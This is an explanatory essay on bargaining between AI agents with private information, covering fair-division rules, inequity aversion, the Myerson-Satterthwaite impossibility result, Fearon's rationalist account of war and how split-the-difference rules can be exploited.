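# Bargaining between AI agents with private information, and whether fairness rules prevent conflict

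## Bargaining, private information and fairness rules: the basics

Bargaining is the process by which two or more parties agree on how to share a gain that none of them can get alone. Economists have studied it formally since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with human buyers, firms and states in mind. Software agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) now do some bargaining on people's behalf. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, mention Walmart, which uses negotiating agents from the company Pactum for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and a recent competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Such an agent usually knows its own side's limit but has to guess the other's, so the two sides can miss a deal that both would have preferred. One proposed remedy is for agents to follow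 fairness rules instead of each holding out for the best terms it can get.

In the simplest case, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over one item that costs the seller 1.00 and is worth 2.00 to the buyer. A sale at 1.30 leaves the seller 0.30 better off and the buyer 0.70 better off. The two gains add up to 1.00 at any price, and this total is the surplus, the gain from a deal compared with no deal. The seller's 1.00 and the buyer's 2.00 are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each still prefers a deal to none. The disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal, here zero for both. If the buyer can get the same item elsewhere for 1.70, the buyer's payoff without a deal is 0.30, the buyer's reservation price drops to 1.70, and the surplus shrinks to 0.70.

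A bargaining problem is a situation, like this one, with several mutually beneficial outcomes over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, represents it as a set of feasible payoff pairs and a disagreement point. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. Every price from 1.00 to 2.00 is Pareto-optimal, because changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. Walking away is not Pareto-optimal, so the criterion rules out the missed sale, but it doesn't help in choosing between 1.05 and 1.95.

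The Nash equilibrium, game theory's main tool for predicting behaviour, does not determine the price either. It is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment with LLM buyers and sellers, both sides name a price at the same moment in each round, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. In a single round with known limits, both naming 1.20 is an equilibrium, and so is both naming 1.80. It is also an equilibrium, with no trade, for the buyer to bid 0.50 and the seller to ask 2.50, because either side could close the gap only by accepting a loss.

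All this assumed that both agents knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Usually each agent knows only its own side's number and has little reason to reveal it. Private information is anything one party knows and the other does not, and a game that contains it is called a game of incomplete information. In the buyer-seller game in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), neither side even knows whether a worthwhile deal exists. If the item were worth only 0.80 to the buyer, no deal would be the right result. A seller's agent that hears "1.50 is too much" cannot tell whether the buyer's agent is bluffing.

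### Four fair divisions

Suppose first that neither party has private information. Most people would call 1.50 the fair price, and three of the four standard formulas give that price. The fourth adds up the parties' gains, so it ranks all prices from 1.00 to 2.00 equally. The formulas give different results once the parties bargain over something other than money.

Suppose the two agents have settled the price and are now bargaining over delivery. With standard delivery, each side gains 4 compared with no deal. The seller can deliver up to four days faster, and each day costs it 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, who cannot pay extra for speed. In the table, u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs to the seller and buyer, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without a deal (zero here), and m₁ and m₂ are the most each could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal (4 and 12).

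| Rule | Deal selected | Days saved | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | best deal with (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Egalitarian | largest value of the smaller gain, min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | largest sum u₁ + u₂ | 4 | 0 | 12 |

All four deals are Pareto-optimal, and each is backed by a principle. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction, here 60%, of the most it could have got. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats all four as welfare functions, formulas that rank outcomes by combining both parties' payoffs, and describes the properties that distinguish each rule. When the set of feasible payoffs is convex, the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies Pareto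 optimality, symmetry between the players, independence from the units used to measure each player's payoff, and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

That last property means that adding options nobody chooses should not change the result. Suppose the seller in the delivery case can also deliver up to two days late, with the same trade-off of 1 against 2. The Nash rule still selects one day saved, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves from 1.6 days to 1 because the seller's largest possible gain has risen from 4 to 6. Kalai and Smorodinsky thought such a shift reasonable, and replaced independence with the requirement that nobody should lose when there is more to share. The egalitarian rule satisfies both requirements, but it can be applied only if a unit of the seller's gain can be compared with a unit of the buyer's.

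Baumann notes that theorists often do not count the utilitarian rule as a bargaining solution, since it can leave a party worse off than no deal. If a fifth day could be saved, the rule would select it because the sum would still go up, with the buyer gaining 14 and the seller losing 1.

Side payments would remove most of the disagreement. If the buyer could pay for speed, both sides would want the full four days, and the first three rules would all split the 12 evenly. If side payments are impossible, two agents that each follow a reasonable principle can fail to agree on a deal.

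A more basic difficulty is that every formula in the table takes both parties' true gains as inputs, and those gains are often private. If a seller's agent claims that each saved day costs 2 when it really costs 1, the Nash rule chooses no saved days instead of one, and the seller's real gain rises from 3 to 4. *Used Car Salesbots?* therefore treats the Nash solution as a reference point for complete information and does not suggest that self-interested agents would reach it in the game as played.

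If two self-interested players know each other's payoffs, take turns making offers and both lose a little from each delay, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient, a result that both Baumann and Clifton cite. Self-interest therefore leads patient bargainers to nearly the same deal as one standard of fairness, but private information makes the two diverge.

### What "fairness" can mean for an agent

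In research on AI bargaining, "bargaining" refers to at least four things, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

The first is a rule for making offers. The best-known example is the split-the-difference rule, which is to trade at the midpoint between the two sides' stated limits or offers. It is a fairness heuristic, a simple rule that sets or judges offers by how evenly they divide the gain, without working out the best reply to what the other side is likely to do. The trading procedure can also apply the rule instead of the agents. In *Used Car Salesbots?* the software computes the midpoint from the bid and the ask, but the buyer can still bid below its true limit and the seller can still ask above its own.

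Other fairness rules determine when an agent refuses an offer, such as one that gives it less than 30% of the surplus. The standard test is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, yet people typically reject offers they find unfair. Clifton points out that such a refusal has the same structure as carrying out a threat, because it harms both players. Being willing to refuse can benefit the responder if the proposer anticipates it and offers more. If the proposer doesn't anticipate it and offers too little, both players lose the surplus.

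Fairness can also be a preference, a part of what the agent is trying to get. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, gave the version that most later work uses. For two players with money payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0), with βᵢ ≤ αᵢ and 0 ≤ βᵢ < 1.

The α term represents dislike of being behind (roughly, envy), and the β term represents dislike of being ahead (guilt). At a price of 1.80, the buyer gains 0.20 and the seller gains 0.80. A buyer with α = 1 gets a utility of 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 from that deal and refuses it, because no deal gives zero. The same buyer accepts any price up to about 1.67, where the buyer gains a third of the surplus. Fehr and Schmidt put no upper limit on α and think some people have values as high as 4. Someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make the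 other side lose $1.25.

Guilt is weaker. Cutting the price by one cent costs the seller a cent and narrows the gap by two, so a seller who is ahead does it willingly only if β is above 0.5. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates α and β for language models, gives typical human values of about 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. With those values, a typical person makes a generous offer more from fear of refusal than from a wish for equality. For the models, the researchers took α from the lowest offer that a model accepted more than half the time and β from its average offer, repeating each set-up 100 times. The β estimate is shaky because an average offer reflects both guilt and fear of refusal.

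Applying the Fehr-Schmidt formula also requires knowing what the other side earns. Fehr and Schmidt note that in every experiment they consider, all the players knew everyone's payoff functions. A buyer's agent lacks this knowledge when the seller's cost is private. At a price of 1.80, it cannot tell whether the seller's cost is 1.00, which would make the deal lopsided, or 1.70, which would make it generous to the buyer.

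The fourth sense is an instruction or a training goal. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on choices that fit a utility function with terms for envy, guilt and Kantian reasoning, which gives weight to what would happen if everybody acted the same way. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) instead assigned objectives to driving agents. The agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%), and the settings with fairness-oriented objectives generally did better than the setting in which both agents were aggressive. This is some evidence that fairness works better than aggression, but much weaker evidence that it works better than self-interest, because an agent told to be aggressive may reject deals that a self-interested agent would accept.

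Fair play should be compared with payoff-maximising play, in which an agent chooses the offer or reply with the highest expected payoff for itself and gives no weight to the other's share. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, such an agent has α and β both equal to zero. An agent with positive α and β still maximises its utility, and Fehr and Schmidt deliberately kept the assumption that players are rational, so an agent can be both fair and strategic.

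Payoff-maximising agents can lose good deals even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the seller's agent, with its cost of 1.00, makes one final offer and thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be 2.00 or 1.40. Asking 1.40 always sells and earns 0.40. Asking 1.99 sells half the time and earns almost 0.50 on average. A payoff-maximising agent therefore asks 1.99, and if the buyer's value is 1.40, it loses a sale that both sides wanted. A fair-minded agent can lose the same sale, because it doesn't know whether the buyer's value is 2.00, which makes the even split 1.50, or 1.40, which makes it 1.20. If it asks 1.50, the buyer who values the good at 1.40 will refuse.

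### Bargaining failure and how to measure it

Bargaining fails when the parties reach no deal, or a delayed or wasteful one, although a deal better for both existed. The obvious measure is the agreement rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal, but it makes sense only where there are gains from trade. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately generate some cases with gains from trade (about 65%) and some without (35%). In the second group, any deal leaves at least one party worse off than walking away, so the agreement rate there is an error rate. Scoring both groups together by agreement rate would reward an agent for accepting every deal.

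Even with that correction, agreement rates can hide most of what matters. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 LLM agents against a simulated counterpart whose limits and behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. The strongest models closed nearly all the deals available to them and still differed in how much they earned. The benchmark's main score, surplus efficiency, is the average share of the surplus that an agent captures, and it factors neatly:

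surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share captured when a deal is reached.

The agreement rate and the agent's share of the surplus need to be reported separately. An agent that closes 90% of possible deals and takes 40% of the surplus in each scores 0.36, as does one that closes 60% and takes 60%. Their owners have no reason to prefer either, but the second agent misses four times as many deals. The relevant measure of whether fairness prevents failure is the share of the total possible surplus that the pair realises together, however they divide it. This can differ from the agreement rate, since missing a sale with a surplus of 0.05 loses less than missing one with a surplus of 1.00.

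Delay can waste much of the surplus even when agents nearly always reach agreement. In 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents over supply contracts, Liang and Xu found that 98.9% ended in agreement and that the agents realised 95.4% of the maximum surplus, before accounting for delay. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25 for payoff-maximising players in that game. When Liang and Xu discounted the surplus for each round, delay lost between 21% and 34% of the maximum. They describe this discounting as a stress test rather than an estimate of real impatience, which seems right for software that can exchange offers in seconds. The loss would matter more in a negotiation where goods spoil or a strike continues in the meantime.

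The last measure is the loss from fighting. When a shopper and a shopkeeper can't agree, both walk away. States, litigants and some AI systems may instead try to take what they could not agree on, and conflict in this sense means that the parties also lose something by fighting. Clifton gives a simple model from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 1 from fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 6 − 1 = 5 to the first country and 4 − 1 = 3 to the second. If they instead trusted a simulator to draw a winner with the same odds, their expected values would be 6 and 4. War therefore wastes a surplus of 2 that a settlement would save.

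### Why cooperative AI research took this up

Clifton wrote the 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. The worry behind it is that the losses from failed negotiations may grow enormously as the parties become more capable. The agenda takes its account of conflict from the study of war. James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational parties would fight for three main reasons: they cannot commit to keeping a settlement, they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or the thing in dispute cannot be divided. Because a lottery can divide the chance of winning a territory that cannot itself be divided, the simulated war removes the third reason but leaves the first two.

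Private information is a greater obstacle to peace when fighting costs less. Clifton cites a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that, when the costs of war are known but each side's strength is private, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. A weak side can pass itself off as a strong one, so the settlement has to satisfy the strongest version of each side. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and the strongest version of each expects to win a war with probability 0.7. Each country must then get at least 7 minus its cost of war, which is possible only if war costs each side 2 or more. If war costs each side 1, each must get at least 6, and no split can satisfy both, even though any two countries that actually meet would save the cost of war by settling.

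In Clifton's agenda, fair divisions give agents a way to choose among many possible peaceful deals. The agents agree on a welfare function, act to maximise it and punish deviations. But Clifton also asks whether training many agents together could lead them to punish those who seem unfair even when doing so leaves them worse off, as humans do, and how that would affect the chances of a peaceful settlement.

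*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, places the subject within a wider list of dangers. It names three ways groups of agents can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make failure more likely, starting with information asymmetry. It uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal when interests partly diverge, so the term includes missed sales as well as wars.

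Their account of bargaining starts from the same choice that the seller's agent faced above. When an agent is uncertain about the other side, demanding more brings a better deal if the demand is accepted but makes a refusal more likely, and sometimes the two sides' demands turn out to be incompatible. Economists have proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what the item is worth to them, no trading procedure can rule out such failures in general. Smarter agents would not obviously help, because the failures come from incentives and not from a lack of skill. Hammond and colleagues warn that "general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default." Bargaining can also fail when each agent serves its own user faithfully, if the users want different things.

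Hammond and colleagues mention fairness among the possible remedies. In earlier experiments with simpler learning agents, an aversion to unequal payoffs improved cooperation in games where individual gain conflicts with the common good. But they caution that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when independent, self-interested companies build the agents and nobody can make them all adopt the change. A fairness rule therefore has to be judged partly by how well it works against agents that do not follow it.

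## Why self-interested bargainers fail to agree when information is private

A bargainer that does not know the other side's limit has to choose between better terms and a better chance of a deal. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. The seller's agent that asked 1.99 instead of 1.40 faced only two kinds of buyer, and it accepted a greater risk of no deal in exchange for a higher price. When the buyer's value can lie anywhere in a range, the same reasoning gives an exact price and an exact figure for the gains lost.

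### A single offer

In the textbook case, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each agent knows its own number but only the range of the other's. Half of all pairs can gain from trading. The average available gain, counting the other half as zero, is 1/6.

Let the seller name one price p, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer accepts if v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the seller expects to earn (p − c)(1 − p). Suppose the seller raises the price by a cent. It earns a cent more from the buyers who still accept, a fraction 1 − p of the total, and loses p − c on each buyer it has just priced out. The best price balances the two effects, 1 − p = p − c, which gives

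p = (1 + c)/2.

A seller with a cost of 0.20 therefore asks 0.60, sells 40% of the time and earns 0.16 on average. If it asked 0.30, it would sell 70% of the time but earn only 0.07 on average. But at 0.60 it turns away every buyer whose value lies between 0.20 and 0.60, even though a sale at some lower price would have left both sides better off.

For a seller with cost c, the expected combined gain to both sides is 3(1 − c)²/8. It would be (1 − c)²/2 if every worthwhile sale went through, so the pair realises 75% of the possible gains whatever the cost. Half of the worthwhile sales fail, but the loss is only 25% because those sales are the less valuable ones.

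### Sealed offers from both sides

Taking away the seller's right to name the price helps somewhat. Chatterjee and Samuelson, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), analysed the double auction, in which both sides submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer offers at least what the seller asks. The *Used Car Salesbots?* experiment used the same rule. If both sides named their true limits, every worthwhile trade would go through, but the buyer does better by offering less than its limit and the seller by asking for more than its own.

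To find out by how much, suppose that each side's offer rises in a straight line with its own limit. The buyer then faces asks spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask, s. If it lowers its bid b by a cent, it saves half a cent on every trade that still happens, because the price is the midpoint. It also loses the trades in which the ask was within that last cent, and each of those was worth v − b to it. The two effects balance when

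(b − s)/2 = v − b, so b = 2v/3 + s/3.

The seller's problem is the mirror image. If the highest bid it could face is h, its best ask a satisfies

(h − a)/2 = a − c, so a = 2c/3 + h/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with zero cost, so s = h/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so h = 2/3 + s/3. Together these give s = 1/4 and h = 3/4, and the strategies are

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12, ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

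Each strategy is the best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.80 and a seller with a cost of 0.20 trade at 0.50. If the value is 0.60 and the cost is 0.40, the buyer bids 0.48 and the seller asks 0.52, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.20.

Gains of size d = v − c occur with density 1 − d. Integrating d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1 gives an average realised gain of 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84%, of the available 1/6.

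In this equilibrium, anyone who knows the strategies can infer a value of 0.60 from a bid of 0.48, so once the offers are open, both sides can see that they have missed a deal that would have benefited both. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) calculate in their survey, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, that this happens in 7/32 of all meetings. The equilibrium survives only if both agents then walk away, because they would make different first offers if they expected to reopen talks.

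The double auction also has many other equilibria, some much less efficient, but there is some evidence that people settle near the linear one. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which subjects captured a large portion of the gains from trade and bid roughly according to the linear strategies.

### The limit on every procedure

Perhaps a cleverer procedure could rescue the remaining 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can. They wanted a procedure with four properties:

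- Trade happens whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never otherwise (ex post efficiency).
- Each side does best by reporting its limit honestly if it expects the other to do the same (incentive compatibility).
- Each side, knowing its own limit but not the other's, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away (individual rationality).
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy (budget balance).

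The theorem is that no procedure has all four properties when the two limits are independent, each can fall anywhere in an interval, and the intervals overlap, so that neither side can be sure there is anything to gain. The theorem also assumes that both parties care only about their expected gain in money.

The honesty condition does not exclude any form of haggling, even though hagglers rarely report their limits honestly. Suppose both sides of a bargaining game play equilibrium strategies, and software takes each side's reported limit and plays the strategy that side would have used with that limit. Each strategy was already the side's best reply, so lying to the software cannot help. Every equilibrium of every bargaining game therefore has an honest procedure with the same results, which economists call the revelation principle. This means that haggling cannot be efficient unless some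 honest procedure is.

The impossibility arises because a procedure must give bargainers enough benefit from reporting their limits honestly that they don't gain by lying. In the earlier case where both limits are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with a value of 0.61 can pretend to have a value of 0.60. It then trades just as often and pays just as much as the 0.60 buyer, but each purchase is worth 0.01 more to it. So a procedure that induces honesty must leave the 0.61 buyer better off than the 0.60 buyer by at least 0.01 times the 0.60 buyer's chance of trading.

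Under an efficient procedure, a buyer with value v trades whenever the seller's cost is below v, which happens with probability v. A buyer with zero value must expect a gain of at least zero. Adding up the steps from there, a buyer with value v must expect a gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same argument gives sellers an average gain of at least 1/6. Buyers and sellers together therefore need at least 1/3 to be honest, but trade creates only 1/6. The shortfall of 1/6 is the smallest subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate for this case.

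They also found that, with uniform limits, the best unsubsidised procedure allows trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The double auction already does this in its linear equilibrium, so 84% of the possible gains is the most any unsubsidised procedure can realise. An intermediary that runs the market for its own profit does best by allowing trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, which cuts the realised gains to half of what was possible.

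### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that bargainers will agree whenever a trade would benefit both, but it does not imply that any particular negotiation will fail or that failures must be large. Every trade lost at the 84% ceiling would have produced a gain below 1/4.

It also does not apply when a gain from trade is certain. If the seller's cost lies somewhere between 0 and 0.40 and the buyer's value between 0.60 and 1, both sides always gain by trading at a fixed price of 0.50, and neither can gain by lying because nothing depends on what they report. Self-interested agents may still not choose such a price. The seller that asked 1.99 had a cost of 1.00 and knew that the buyer's value was at least 1.40, so a gain was certain, but it risked losing the sale to get a higher price. When a gain is certain, bargaining fails because one side has the power to make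 a final demand, and a different procedure could prevent that failure.

The theorem also depends on other assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. Setting the price at 2 and trading only if both agree then completes every worthwhile deal. Even a small chance of values in between makes the impossibility result hold again. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may also be possible when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are correlated. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to an agent however much money it has. Efficient trade then becomes possible if preferences don't depend too strongly on the private information. This exception seems less useful to a company's purchasing agent, because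 one small contract hardly changes how much the company values money.

Competition is a more practical remedy. According to results that Ausubel and colleagues review, in a market with m buyers and m sellers, the gap between each trader's offer and true value shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The lost gains from trade shrink in proportion to 1/m², so they are small with ten traders on each side.

Initial ownership also affects whether an efficient agreement is possible. When one of two partners is to buy the other out of a jointly owned asset and their private values are uniformly distributed, an efficient procedure exists as long as neither owns more than about 79% of the asset. A partner that doesn't know whether it will buy or sell has a seller's reason to exaggerate how much it values the asset and a buyer's reason to understate it, and these partly cancel.

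Private information about quality prevents more trade than private information about limits. Suppose a used car is worth s to its seller and 1.5s to the buyer, and only the seller knows s, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every car should change hands. But at a price p, only sellers who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.5p to its seller and 0.75p to the buyer. The buyer would therefore lose money on average at any price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure produces any trade either.

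### From a missed sale to a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) applies this reasoning to states. It treats war as a costly lottery, as in Powell's model of a territorial dispute. Suppose state A defeats state B with probability p, and fighting costs them fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, respectively. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both would rather accept any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight. The puzzle is why rational states ever fail to agree on such a division.

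Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6. Fighting costs A 10, so it is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A. Fighting costs B either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. It is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B if B's cost is low and 40 − 30 = 10 if B's cost is high. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights.

A can offer 30, which B accepts in either case, and keep 70. Or it can offer 10, which B accepts only if its cost is high. If A thinks that this has probability 0.7, the low offer is worth

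0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78.

This is more than 70, so A gambles, and war follows 30% of the time even though neither side has made a mistake. A would play safe if the chance of a high cost were below one half, or if its own cost of fighting were above about 37. Fearon proves more generally that when B's costs can vary continuously and A's costs are small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

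The gamble wastes 20 whenever war breaks out, or 6 on average. A still gains 8 because B loses 14. Any fixed division giving B between 30 and 50 would have prevented war whatever B's cost, but A has no reason to agree to one in advance because it expects more from gambling.

Fearon argues that lack of information cannot explain a war that both sides could avoid by talking, so an explanation must also show why B doesn't simply tell A that its cost is low. He answers that a B with a high cost would make the same claim to get 30 instead of 10, so A has no reason to believe the claim from either type. He proves that costless announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. This result does not apply to verifiable evidence of B's cost.

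Costly signals can show resolve better than words, but only if they are less costly for the side that is really ready to fight. Burning its own money would not prove B's resolve, because a B with a high cost of war would be even more willing to do it than a B with a low cost, since better terms are worth 20 more to it. Mobilising troops is a useful signal because it raises the danger of war, which a resolute state fears less. An attempt to prevent a miscalculation can therefore make war more likely.

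Fearon's main illustration is July 1914. Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia would have issued them in any case. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Fearon questioned how often private information about military strength matters. If it often did, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when a rival refuses to back down, and he knew of no clear case of this. He found it very common for leaders to revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. The 30% risk above also depends on A making a single final offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, let the two states exchange offers and counteroffers. Their model has equilibria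 that end in a peaceful agreement, as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with comparable power and conflicting goals. Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. The first two reasons fit Fearon's account neatly, but Fearon would call the third bounded rationality, which sharing information would not resolve.

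### Learning over several rounds

One objection is that real bargainers make more than one offer. Skilled ones probe, watch how the other side responds and adjust. This objection is largely right when a deal is certain to produce a gain.

The seller in the earlier example has a cost of 1.00 and faces a buyer whose value is equally likely to be 2.00 or 1.40. Suppose the seller can keep making offers after a refusal, but each round of delay shrinks all gains by 10%. If the first price is low enough for a 2.00 buyer to accept, the seller infers from a refusal that the value is 1.40 and drops its price to 1.40. A 2.00 buyer foresees this. Waiting would give it 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so it pays at most 1.46 now. The seller asks 1.46, then 1.40, and earns 0.41 on average. Both kinds of buyer end up with the item. The only loss is a tenth of the 0.40 gain from trading with the 1.40 buyer, or 0.02 on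 average, compared with 0.20 under the single offer of 1.99.

If the rounds come faster, the first price falls towards 1.40 and the loss disappears. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist who can cut its price at any moment loses its monopoly power. The seller would much rather commit itself, because a believable promise never to go below 1.99 would earn it almost 0.50. So if an AI agent's owner can visibly lock it to a final offer, the failures that repeated offers had removed come back.

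When neither side is sure that a gain exists, the theorem still applies however many rounds the bargaining lasts. Ausubel and colleagues explain that if both sides discount the future at the same rate, a deal delayed until its value has fallen by 40% has the same expected payoffs as a 60% chance of a deal now. Any sequence of offers is then equivalent to some one-shot procedure, so the 84% ceiling still holds when limits are uniformly distributed. Bargainers can learn each other's limits over several rounds, but the delay reduces the value of any deal they reach.

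Delay can carry information because it hurts some parties more than others. A buyer that would gain more from a deal loses more by waiting, so a buyer that holds out probably places a low value on the good. Similarly, a firm that can afford high wages settles early, while one that can't endures a strike to prove it. During the 1984 negotiations between General Motors' Canadian arm and the car workers' union, a film crew recorded a union leader saying that the company might convince him it had no more to give "after a month, but not after five days."

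The statistical evidence is less clear than the anecdote. Strikes occurred in 10 to 20% of the contract negotiations that Ausubel and colleagues review and lasted about 40 days on average in the United States. If strikes reveal a firm's ability to pay, longer ones should end in lower wages. One American study found that wages were 3% lower for every 100 days of strike, and another found no significant relationship. Researchers usually cannot observe the private information even afterwards, so they have considerable freedom to choose assumptions that fit the data.

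In theory, signalling by delay can use up almost all the gains from trade. Suppose a seller reveals its cost by how long it waits before making a serious offer. A low-cost seller that reveals its cost early gets a poor price, by the same logic as the Coase conjecture, so it is tempted to wait and pass for a high-cost seller. High-cost sellers must wait a very long time to remove that temptation. Ausubel and colleagues report that in two models of this kind, the chance of any trade falls towards zero as the time between offers shrinks. Software agents that can reply in seconds are close to that limit. The same survey describes equilibria of repeated-offer games that come arbitrarily close to the 84% ceiling, so theory alone does not determine how much fast bargainers will lose.

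The type of cost each round imposes also matters. If each round costs a fixed fee instead of a fraction of the gain, waiting costs high-value and low-value buyers the same, so a seller can't infer a buyer's value from their willingness to wait. An AI agent's computing bill is a cost of this sort. In the fixed-fee model that Ausubel and colleagues describe, trade happens in the first round or not at all, and less often than it could under the best procedure.

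Some evidence suggests that patience helps bargainers. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. In their tournament of five language models, high opening demands, measured concessions and patience were associated with the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. A model that starts with a high demand and then concedes can learn from each refusal and still close the deal, whereas the seller in the single-offer case loses the sale if the buyer refuses.

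## Splitting the difference when values are private

An agent that wants to split the difference needs two numbers to split between. It can ask both sides for their limits, use the offers they have made, or use only facts that both sides know. Suppose a seller's cost is 0.10, a buyer's value is 0.70, and the only shared knowledge is that costs and values lie between 0 and 1. If both sides state their limits honestly, the midpoint is 0.40. If the seller's last ask was 0.60 and the buyer's last offer was 0.30, the midpoint of the offers is 0.45. The midpoint of the publicly known range is 0.50. Only 0.40 divides the surplus equally, and that midpoint depends on both sides telling the truth.

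### Trading at the midpoint of stated limits

Let cost c and value v again be independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both agents state their true limits and trade at the midpoint, every worthwhile trade happens. The average gain is 1/6 per meeting, and each agent gets half of that, 1/12.

Now suppose that only the seller's agent is honest and the buyer's agent knows this. If the buyer bids b, it trades whenever c is below b, which happens with probability b. The trade-off is the same as in the double auction, except that the lowest ask is now zero, so the best bid satisfies

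b/2 = v − b, so b = 2v/3.

A buyer with a value v of 0.60 therefore bids 0.40. Its expected gain is v²/3, or 0.12, compared with v²/4, or 0.09, if it bid honestly. Shading the bid raises the expected gain by a third whatever the buyer's value, so the average over all buyers rises from 1/12 to 1/9. When they trade, the honest seller gets half the gap between the bid b and its cost. Its expected gain is b²/4, or v²/9, which averages 1/27 over all buyers.

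The table compares these two cases with the double-auction equilibrium, in which both sides shade their offers, and with a fixed price of 1/2 that each side can only accept or refuse.

| Case | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Worthwhile trades completed | Possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, trade at midpoint | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/12 (0.083) | 100% | 100% |
| Honest seller, buyer bids 2v/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/27 (0.037) | 67% | 89% |
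| Both strategic, trade at midpoint | 9/128 (0.070) | 9/128 (0.070) | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/16 (0.063) | 1/16 (0.063) | 50% | 75% |

Two honest agents do better than two strategic ones, so the midpoint rule works if both sides follow it. But each side can gain by cheating an honest partner. A rule's exploitability is how much a counterpart can gain at an agent's expense by adapting to the rule. When a strategic buyer faces an honest seller, the buyer gains 0.028 and the seller loses 0.046, more than half of what it would have had if both were honest. The honest seller would have been better off with the fixed price.

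The pair with one honest agent still realises more of the surplus than the pair with none. If an experiment measured only the total surplus, the honest seller's agent would look like an improvement, even though its owner lost money to every buyer that had worked out the rule.

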